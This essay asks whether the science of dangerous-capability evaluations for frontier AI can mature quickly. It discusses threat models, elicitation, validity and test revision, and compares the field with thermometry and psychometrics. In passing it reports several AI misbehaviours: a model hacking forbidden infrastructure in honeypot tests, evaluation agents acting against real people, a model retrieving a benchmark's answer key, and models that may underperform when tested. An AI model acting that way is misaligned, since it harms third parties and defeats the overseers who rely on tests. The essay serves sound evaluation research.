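# Can the Science of Evaluating Dangerous AI Capabilities Mature Quickly?

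## What these evaluations are, and what a mature science of them could say

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The main harms are biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI research that outpaces human control. Evaluators test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Testing is necessary because training produces abilities that engineers did not add individually, so nobody can infer what a model can do from its design. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then".

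Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that requires the company to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests produce certain results, and governments have begun running their own tests. Important decisions therefore depend on the quality of the tests. Whether a reliable science of such testing can develop in years rather than decades is an open question, and judging it requires some idea of what a test involves and what a good one would let people conclude.

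### One evaluation from start to finish

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model as four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design safe proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it can, they take some action, such as holding back the release. OpenAI followed all four steps for cyberattacks when it assessed its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

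An evaluation starts from a threat model, a stated path from an AI capability to a particular harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two. A malicious person might use the model to attack well-protected systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers (zero-days), or the model might carry out a similar attack without being asked.

It would be irresponsible to test whether a model could break into a power grid by having it attack one, so evaluators use proxies. OpenAI used ExploitBench, a collection of known software flaws for which the model has to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that became known more recently. Experts also led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system.

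The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero however able it is, so evaluators try to prevent refusals. OpenAI reported Astra's benchmark results under the access settings it reserves for defensive security work, which are looser than those ordinary users get.

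Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. On the newer flaws, it ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also used two zero-days in those tests, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. In the expert-led work, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

Evaluators compare such results with a capability threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that safeguards must change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and requires safeguards during development too for a "Critical" model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help,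 or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither condition sets a numerical cutoff, and how many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI weighed scores and expert assessments together and decided that Astra was Critical. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions at first.

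Government bodies and independent organisations such as Apollo Research also run such tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, often gets access to a model before its launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies increasingly rely on outsiders but often give them limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Developers largely make the decisions that these tests inform, including whether to continue training, which safeguards to build and who can use the model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

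The discussion so far concerns capability, which is what a system can do when someone makes it try. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, and the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI also gave both models "honeypot" tasks, which were very hard or impossible exercises with an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests. Astra, the more capable of the two, never did. Astra's result is weaker evidence than Sol's because, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a honeypot can expose bad behaviour but cannot establish good behaviour, since a system that recognised the trap might also leave it alone.

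### Ruling in and ruling out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had it. These two kinds of claim need different kinds of evidence.

One verified success is enough to rule a capability in for the task tested, though how far the ability carries over to other settings remains open. Barnett and Thiergart accordingly call such results lower bounds on what the system can do. To rule a capability out, evaluators have to infer that the model cannot do a task from the observation that it did not, which requires an assumption about the task and another about the effort.

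To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluation needs a task that any model with that capability would pass. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the real thing. Suppose the worry is that a model could coach a novice through growing a pathogen, and the proxy is a written quiz on laboratory methods. A model that fails the quiz probably cannot coach anybody, so the quiz is of some use for ruling out the capability. A pass is only weak evidence that the model can coach, because coaching takes much more than answering quiz questions. A trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work with the model's help is better for ruling the capability in. Success in the trial is strong evidence of the capability, but failure may be due to the novices.

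How much a failed test shows depends on the effort put into bringing out the ability. Suppose evaluators start with a 50% probability that a model has the ability, and a model without it always fails. A failed test lowers that probability to about 5% if their methods would bring out a real ability 95% of the time, but only to 33% if they would bring it out half the time. Evaluators seldom know which of these success rates is closer to their own.

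Evaluations can badly underestimate a model and lead people to rule out an ability it has. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

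Trying hard to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave its agents (models that act through tools over many steps) internet access to match what an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October 2026, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

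Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests which only observe behaviour cannot set any upper bound on a model's capabilities. This is hard to dispute as a claim about certainty, but it matters less when the threat is human misuse. As they acknowledge, evaluators then only need to do better than the attackers would, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Evaluators can reasonably claim to do better than an amateur, but mostly not better than a state's intelligence service or anyone who has stolen the model. When the worry is a system acting on its own, there is no attacker to compare themselves with, so evaluators cannot use that comparison to decide when they have tested enough.

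### Reliability, construct validity and predictive validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures, and predictive validity is how well its results forecast what happens outside the test. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it first used on models in late 2026, is an example.

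AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can find and exploit a way through a well-designed network in which nobody has deliberately planted one. The model started on a machine with network access but no login and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

Its reliability looks excellent. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Results from language models are not always this consistent. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) cites work in which subtle changes to prompt formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

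Zero Energy fell short on construct validity. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, so they effectively began with part of the break-in done. The score was consistent, but it measured what a model can do from a foothold inside the network, and AISI had meant the test to include gaining that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. In other cases, the model's own behaviour changes what a test measures. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that recognises a benchmark and retrieves its answer key, so its score partly reflects skill at web research.

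Nobody yet knows how well results on Zero Energy predict what AI can do in real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no human defenders, cloud services or real users. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. It could therefore be easier or harder to attack than a real network, and it would take a comparison with real attacks to show which.

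For some harms, there is no outside standard against which to check an evaluation's scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats predictive validity as one form of criterion validity, the agreement of a score with such a standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its assessment because no established standard exists for the properties it examines.

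A test's results can still be useful for prediction when it is unclear what the test measures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard of 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of which are supposed to measure economically useful work. Those four did not form a separate statistical factor, which counts against their measuring a distinct ability. Yet the full set of benchmarks contained predictive information that a single overall index missed, and the economic benchmarks contributed some of it. Zhu predicted only scores on other benchmarks, so the results do not show that benchmarks can predict harm.

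### Questions for a mature field

Apollo Research listed in January 2024 what a mature field of evaluation should be able to answer. Slightly reworded, the questions are these:

1. What precisely does the evaluation measure, and is there strong agreement that this is a good way to measure it?
2. How much of the range of possible inputs to the system did it cover?
3. How well do the results hold up under different conditions?
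4. Do reruns give the same result?
5. Can evaluators attach a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict future ones?

Zero Energy is strong on reruns but weak on coverage, because it tests only one network with one goal. If the runs were independent, its twelve successes in twelve runs support, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% on that network. That is more than enough to show that the capability exists, but far more runs would be needed to show that a bad outcome is rare. Showing with the same confidence that it happens less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 trials without a single occurrence. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, those trials would cost about $5 million, and they would still have to resemble normal use.

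Evaluators did worst at prediction. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but two did. Yet developers' policies rely on similar forecasts, since developers look for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can currently show that the precursors will come first, or that they will come early enough to leave time to act.

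Apollo Research calls a field "mature" only when it is "ready for law", with widely agreed techniques and well-defined consequences for any particular result, as in aviation after about 1960. A field can be useful long before that. After Zero Energy, Haigh urged organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours and to take legacy systems offline if they could not maintain them. He acknowledged that this advice was not new, and it would have been sound even if the test had overstated the danger. OpenAI likewise relied on preliminary results when it first paused some work on Astra, a decision it could reverse. For purposes like these, a test only has to be good enough to inform a judgement.

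If a legal or billion-dollar decision rests on a test, the test has to hold up when someone contests it. Apollo Research imagines a company that stands to lose a great deal by not releasing a model and fights the decision in court. The company's lawyers would want to know the test's error rate and why the threshold was set where it was. OpenAI could decide for itself what "many hardened systems" meant, but a regulator that imposed the same verdict on an unwilling developer would have to defend its interpretation.

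How good the science must be also depends on whether regulators have to prove danger or developers have to prove safety. A regulator would have to show that a model has a dangerous capability, which a recorded demonstration can largely do, while a developer would have to show that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart want the burden on the developer. Companies would publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, outside experts would review them, and development would stop where the justification fell short. They also think that many of those assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so their rule, applied strictly today, would stop a good deal of development. If the burden were on the regulator, the same gaps in the science would mostly let development continue.

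## The argument for rapid progress and the arguments against it

The main reason to expect evaluation science to mature quickly is that it studies software. Evaluators usually make this argument in passing, and it has no standard published statement. Its parts are in print, though, and they fit together as follows:

1. The subject is software, so researchers can copy, reset and alter it at will.
2. They can run many trials in parallel.
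3. Programs can score many of those trials, so results come back within hours.
4. Researchers can therefore try rival methods on the same model at once and keep whichever works best.
5. The field mostly lacks the people and money to do more of this, so more of both will buy progress.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a tight feedback loop, in which evaluators can try a method and quickly get a clear signal about whether it worked. Suppose an evaluator is comparing two prompts to see which brings out more of a model's skill at exploiting software flaws. She can give each prompt to 500 fresh copies of the model and have a program check which exploits run. If one prompt succeeds 40% of the time and the other 50%, the gap is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks are short, she could have this result the same day. People can't be tested repeatedly in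 this way, because they remember a problem once they have tried it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the premises about software at length in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, although he is writing about what AI systems want, not what they can do. He points out that scientists understand people mainly through their behaviour, even though controlled experiments on humans are slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law. Researchers who find a worrying behaviour in a model can test many related inputs at computer speed, vary one thing at a time, and track how the behaviour changes during training. Carlsmith imagines researchers pressing a button after each change to a model and seeing a summary of its behaviour on every input that is safe to try. He thinks these advantages could let the study of AI behaviour "catch up fast" with the study of human behaviour.

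Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) comes closest to a published source for premise 5. It warns of a shortage of good tests and holds that the underlying problems are "solvable with more resources, people, and time". Some evaluators compare the work ahead with the progress from the first transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models, to GPT-3.5 five years later. That progress took money and many design choices, but mostly it took more of what people were already doing. The comparison is too favorable to evaluation, because the people who built GPT-3.5 could track their progress by the model's error at predicting text, and evaluators have no equally good measure of whether a test has improved.

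More people may not bring proportionately more progress either. Evaluation research is easy to start but hard to do well, so a handful of excellent tests may be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones. Each arbitrary choice in a test's design also gives its makers another way to get the result they hoped for.

### The slow steps set the pace

Apollo Research also gives the figure that most weakens the argument for rapid progress. It reports that running tests is often only a small part of the effort and cost of evaluation, and gives 10% as an example. A small research team can spend months developing one suite of good tests before anyone runs it. If running the tests took exactly 10% of the effort and became instantaneous, the whole job would go only about 1.11 times as fast (1/0.9), so six months of work would still take 5.4 months.

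The general rule, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, is that if a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. AI help with building the tests could therefore matter much more than running them faster. To take invented numbers, suppose that running the tests is 10% of the work and becomes instantaneous, and that AI makes another 60% five times faster. That 60% shrinks to 12% and the other 30% doesn't change, so the whole job goes 1/(0.30 + 0.12), or 2.4, times as fast. A six-month job would take two and a half months. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the remaining 30% would limit the speedup to 3.3 times.

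This arithmetic is rough in two ways. It treats effort as calendar time, but ten teams can build ten suites at once, whereas hiring more people doesn't make cells grow faster in a dish. It also assumes that each suite is used only once. Suppose building a suite takes 90 units and each run takes 10. Running it on ten models brings the total to 190, and making the runs instantaneous would cut that to 90, more than doubling the pace. Fast, parallel running therefore helps most when a test stays useful for a long time.

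Apollo Research gives examples of the slow work. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from real projects, became a common proxy for a model's ability to do AI research. A significant number of the problems turned out to be underspecified or unsolvable, so earlier scores were misleading. Producing a corrected version meant hiring many skilled engineers to check the problems one by one. Interpreting results is slow too. After testing OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, Apollo Research found it hard to turn notable results into clear conclusions or concrete advice for the developer. It was unclear what level of ability should count as dangerous, the evidence might not have been enough to decide, and the testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability. Running a thousand more copies would have helped only a little with any of this.

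How much of the slow work AI can take over depends on whether people can tell good output from bad. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people should be most optimistic about automating research they can check by experiment or formal proof. They can check test code this way, but not a decision about whether a harmless proxy captures the hard part of making a weapon. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such decisions "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

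The paper argues that giving these fuzzy tasks to AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. Training would tend to remove only the mistakes that human reviewers notice. The agents' mistakes might not look like human mistakes, and some of their arguments might be too hard for anyone to judge. Agents with the same weights and training data would also tend to make the same errors, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among people. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, but much of its argument should also apply to evaluation, since judging a threat model or a proxy is a fuzzy task too. A fivefold speed-up on such tasks is worth much less if people have to spend the time they saved looking for errors.

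### Fast tests and informative tests

Since at least 2023, evaluators have sorted their tests along two axes. One runs from automated tests, which give a number quickly and cheaply, to months of probing by experts. The other runs from tests of precursor abilities to direct evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Quicker tests tend to measure precursors, and slower ones tend to give more direct evidence. For example, a quiz on laboratory methods is quick and measures a precursor, while OpenAI's expert-led attacks on a hardened browser took skilled labour and showed something close to the actual danger.

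The argument for rapid progress is strongest for quick, automated tests, especially in cybersecurity. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a test like ExploitBench can be fast and still measure something fairly close to the harm. Expert probing is expensive and partly subjective because it needs people to judge whether the model finished a task, and sometimes to stand in for the outside world, for instance when the model tries to deceive somebody. The expense is the easier problem, since a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can afford a few per cent of that for testing. More money does less to reduce the subjectivity, which matters if a regulator is going to rely on the judgement.

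The trade-off is harsher in biology. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the companies' testing policies, wrote a primer on it for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. The primer describes a series of experiments, each easier to run than the one before. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask determined people with no relevant expertise to make and release a weapon, some with an AI model's help and some without. A laboratory version would have them do comparable work with a harmless organism, but it would be expensive and take a long time. In the quickest version, evaluators ask the model questions about biology and compare its answers with those of people. Karnofsky noted that such question sets were the most common approach at the time.

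His most useful suggestion, which falls in between, is to have participants do the laboratory work while a human expert plays the role of a future AI model and advises them over a chat service. The experiment would be slow, but it would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Evaluators could also use the transcripts to write automated tests. For example, they might show a model a participant's photograph of a failing procedure and check whether its diagnosis matches the expert's.

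The best answer to the objection about slow steps is that one slow experiment can make many fast tests more informative. This works only while the fast tests' results keep tracking those of slow experiments, and checking that requires another slow experiment.

### Harms without precedents, and a target that moves

Even if researchers can revise evaluations quickly, they need real-world evidence to correct them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power, where analysts quantify a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. Drug trials similarly track predefined health indicators. For weapons made with AI help, he found no dangerous systems to examine, no incidents to study and no statistics for estimating how often incidents would happen. He thought that well-grounded answers might have to wait until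 there were systems that clearly posed the risk, by which time the risk might already be serious.

That was in December 2024, and it is no longer quite true of cybersecurity. Researchers can now study Astra's use of two previously unknown flaws, and the runs in which AISI's agents acted against real people. For biological weapons, they can at least break the threat model into steps and test some of them separately. If novices with a human expert on call still failed at the laboratory work, an AI adviser of the same quality would be less worrying. Experiments like this can show whether people could get past a particular step, but not how many would try, so the overall size of the risk remains uncertain.

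Models also change while people are studying them. Apollo Research's "evals gap" is the difference between the tests that exist and the tests needed for rigorous claims about safety. It found a consensus among the people it spoke to that existing tests amounted to spot checks, and it expected the gap to widen without a deliberate effort. A more capable model can do more things, so there is more to test, and the tests have to be more complicated. Question-and-answer sets once covered most of the behaviour that mattered, but testing an agent requires long tasks in realistic surroundings, which take longer to build. Doubling the output of good tests would not bring the field closer to catching up if the number it needed also doubled.

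*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) makes a similar complaint. It argues that sciences refine their instruments over time, whereas AI researchers produce static benchmarks that they expect to be much less useful within months. The problem is worst for slow experiments. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its testing policy, it reported that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

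An evaluation result can still be useful after a newer model has replaced the one tested. A reassuring result loses most of its value by then, but a finding that the old model gave novices substantial help keeps much of its value, because the new model probably does too. Good procedures for finding broken test questions, or for recording how hard the evaluators tried, also carry over to the next model.

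Greater capability also undermines premise 1, because researchers can alter and rerun software at will only while the trials are safe. Carlsmith notes that fewer inputs are safe to try as models improve, because a model with strong enough hacking or manipulation skills can do harm during the test. Better containment makes more tests possible, but building it is another slow step. AISI's pause on its highest-risk cyber tests is an early example. Carlsmith adds that some tasks take months or need very expensive equipment, so nobody can run them in large numbers even when they are safe.

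### Whether testing behaviour can be enough

A subject may also behave differently under test. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, recalls that in 2015 the American environmental regulator caught Volkswagen cars reducing their pollution in laboratory tests, while on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the legal limit. A model that recognised a test could likewise hold back in every parallel trial, so running more trials would not expose the problem. Premise 1 partly answers this objection, because evaluators can alter the model. They can train it directly on the task they care about, and only an unusually sophisticated model could keep underperforming while the training rewarded success.

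Since 2023, some alignment researchers have argued for understanding-based evaluations, which would examine whether a developer can explain what kind of model it has made and why it turned out that way. Capability tests would continue, and developers would have to show more understanding as their models became more capable. These researchers think that behaviour is the wrong thing to rely on because catching a deceptive model means outwitting a capable adversary, which could be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive.

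Nobody knows what would count as proof that we understand a model. One candidate, causal scrubbing, scrambles the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant to some behaviour and checks whether the behaviour persists. An explanation under which every part of the model is relevant would pass because it leaves nothing to scramble, even though it would explain nothing. If regulators insisted on such proof now, evaluation would have to wait for interpretability, which is a less developed science.

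The case for insisting on a theory of how a model works is also weaker for capabilities than for motives. People can accept that Astra is able to write exploits without such a theory, though a theory matters more for ruling an ability out.

Some people doubt that effective evaluations can exist even in principle. They complain that researchers have concluded such tests must be possible because they badly want them. They argue that it would take something close to a complete science of AI to show that a model can't do something, whatever elicitation methods people later invent. This seems right as an objection to guarantees. Defenders of evaluation reply that they can aim for a probabilistic forecast instead. For example, they could estimate what a well-funded group would get the model to do within four years, and require safeguards if the upper end of the estimate crossed a threshold.

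Evaluators could test whether such forecasts are possible by measuring how a model's performance rises with the effort they put into elicitation. If the gains shrink in a regular way, evaluators can extrapolate to levels of effort they have not tried. But if a new method sometimes makes a thoroughly tested model ten times better, any well-calibrated forecast will be too wide to reassure anyone. The jump that Naptime's scaffolding produced in GPT-4 Turbo's performance is a bad sign, though a sudden gain is less surprising if the earlier effort was weak. Finding out should not take decades, because software makes such experiments easy to run. Learning that these forecasts are impossible would also be useful, because it would be a reason for more caution about AI development.

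A commenter on Apollo Research's 2024 call for a science of evals also thought the field should focus less on firm bounds and more on prediction. The commenter observed that biologists have fewer firm bounds than physicists, yet governments still eventually make policy when biologists start talking about a new coronavirus.

### Releasing early and revising

Karnofsky takes a middle position. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risk, with settled practices for managing it, could easily take decades, as it has in other industries. He therefore rejects both stopping AI development until risk management can give high assurance and letting development continue while delaying regulation until the science is ready. He argues that both look less attractive once people see how long the wait could be.

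Karnofsky proposes developing risk management the way technology companies develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it, while slower research continues. His examples are the companies' testing policies, which he calls if-then commitments. Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory", OpenAI marked its own "Beta", and Anthropic described its commitments as a "current best guess". Karnofsky concedes that such documents are vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics should focus less on these flaws and more on how often companies revise the documents and whether they resolve the questions they list as open. In 2024 he found that the companies fell short of that standard, with few public revisions and many firms yet to publish anything.

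Governments cannot copy this method easily, because each change to a law means a new political fight and an agency is hard to abolish once it has powers. Karnofsky suggests lighter measures. A law could require companies to publish their practices and submit to outside audits while leaving the details to them. Governments could set up expert institutes that publish advice without power to enforce it, and expand or reduce their role depending on how well they perform. Legislatures could also give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms and let judges weigh the facts of each case. His position leaves companies a good deal of freedom, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

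### Whether revision converges on the truth

Quick revision improves a method only if the revisers can find out where they went wrong. Some errors come to light quickly. An engineer can discover that a test question has no solution, and underestimates of a model tend to surface because somebody eventually gets the model to do more. Apollo Research noted in 2024 that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release, tricking it into answering requests it should refuse. Evaluators can also produce such feedback on purpose. After spending $1 million on elicitation, they could predict what $10 million would achieve, spend the larger sum on a few models, and see how far off they were.

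Repeating a test quickly does not reveal that it measures the wrong thing. Suppose novices with AI help complete a harmless laboratory task 60% of the time, but the task omits the step at which most real attempts would fail, and the true success rate for the whole process is 10%. With 100 attempts, the 95% margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts, it falls to about one point, but the estimate is still 50 points too high. To find the mistake, somebody has to suspect that the task is missing a step and then run a different experiment.

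Anthropic's policy, which came before OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, is the longest trial of Karnofsky's method. He joined the company full time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The second came almost thirteen months after the first, while the latest four came out about four to six weeks apart. The policy now meets the standard Karnofsky set in 2024, at least on pace.

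The revisions settled much less about whether models were dangerous. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but it found them far more ambiguous and concluded that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not good evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that the early thinking behind such policies overestimated how much the world would learn from capability evaluations. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could not show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

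Without a clear signal about danger, other pressures have more influence on the revisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that one justification for the rewrite was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because under the old policy this would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Removing that incentive could make the company's assessments more honest, but it also made the policy less demanding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky describes the changes as learning from design flaws. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the number of versions does not show which is closer to the truth.

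The same policy had more success with its safeguards. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, though he is unsure that the result justified the effort. Engineers could quickly test those defences by having people attack them, but evaluators had no comparably quick way to check whether a model would really help someone make a weapon.

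## How long other measurement sciences took

Karnofsky guesses, based on other industries, that managing AI risk well could take decades. Apollo Research uses aviation as its model. By its account, pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably until about 1920. Companies and governments began to agree on basic standards between about 1920 and 1950. The United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the International Civil Aviation Organization followed in 1944, though not every country adopted its standards straight away. It was only after about 1960, nearly sixty years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, that statistical analysis began to back the standards and regulators wrote and enforced more detailed rules.

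This number doesn't apply directly to AI. Engineers spent much of that time inventing aircraft, and there were no jet airliners to test in 1920. Apollo Research offers the dates as a loose analogy and doesn't say which part of the work was slow. Other fields show more clearly where the time went.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Thermometry is the best precedent for the view that evaluators can make progress without understanding how models work inside. The philosopher Hasok Chang traced its history in a book, and NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, go through that book chapter by chapter.

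A thermometer maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on the instrument. Around 1600, the physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. Later makers tried the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand could bear. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The Royal Society did not form a committee to recommend fixed points until 1776.

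Water doesn't always boil at the same temperature, which was a problem for using its boiling point to calibrate thermometers. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then boiled at 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the temperature of the steam instead, which was much steadier. Steam had worked as the standard for about a century when John Aitken found out why in 1880–81. Steam condenses on dust, and ordinary air nearly always contains enough dust for it to condense at the fixed point. In dust-free air, steam can cool below that temperature without turning back into water.

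Thermometers also disagreed between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26, although all three matched at 0 and 100. Nobody could tell which was right without already knowing the true temperature. De Luc tried to calculate it by mixing hot and cold water, but he had to assume that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, but his reasoning relied on a theory physicists later abandoned, in which heat was a material substance.

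In 1847 Henri Victor Regnault avoided the problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. According to the NYU notes, mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault adopted the air thermometer for high temperatures without needing a theory of heat to justify the choice.

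Regnault was testing reliability, and AI evaluators could copy his method quickly. Several teams could each build a test of the same ability, run the tests on the same models and see whether the results agree. They may well disagree, since Apollo Research cites a finding by Anthropic that relabelling the answers from (A) to (1) can change accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But even agreement wouldn't be enough to show that the tests measure the intended ability. If two types of thermometer had each given consistent readings but disagreed with each other, Regnault's test could not have shown which type was right. Zero Energy's scores were also consistent, but they did not measure what AISI intended.

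Thermometry also started from a rough standard, because people can feel that boiling water is hotter than snow. They used that sense to check the first thermometers, then used thermometers to correct its errors, such as lukewarm water feeling cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Cyber evaluators can start the same way, because security experts have a comparable sense of which exploits are hard, but nobody has much sense of how far a chatbot would get a novice towards a working pathogen.

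### Psychological tests and the late arrival of validity

Psychologists have always had plenty of data, because a school can test hundreds of children in a morning. By 1927, Charles Spearman could show that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, which he attributed to a general factor, *g*. But Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl did not set out construct validity as the field now understands it until 1955, when psychologists had been collecting scores for half a century.

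The statistics kept improving. In a model that Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance *p* that someone answers a question correctly depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. A questionnaire that fits this model gives repeatable results. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that a good fit does not determine what the questionnaire measures. To find that out, psychologists check whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute agree, and whether the attribute relates to other things as their theory predicts. Some critics still argue that psychologists have never seriously tested whether such attributes are quantities.

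Psychological tests became useful long before anyone settled the arguments over what they measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that IQ correlates highly with many achievements that people associate with intelligence. Universities use entrance tests because they expect the scores to predict how students will do. But checking that prediction means waiting for the students to finish their degrees, however quickly the tests can be marked. AI evaluation today looks similar, with many scores and few outcomes to compare them with.

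### What daily checking bought weather forecasters

Weather forecasters get faster and more regular feedback than people in any other field here. They can check their skill objectively every day, all over the world, which Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, call a "fundamental advantage" over many other sciences. The idea of computing the weather from the laws of physics dates from around 1900. Researchers in Princeton first tried it on an electronic computer in 1950, reconstructing weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954. Computers weren't powerful enough to solve the full equations until the 1970s.

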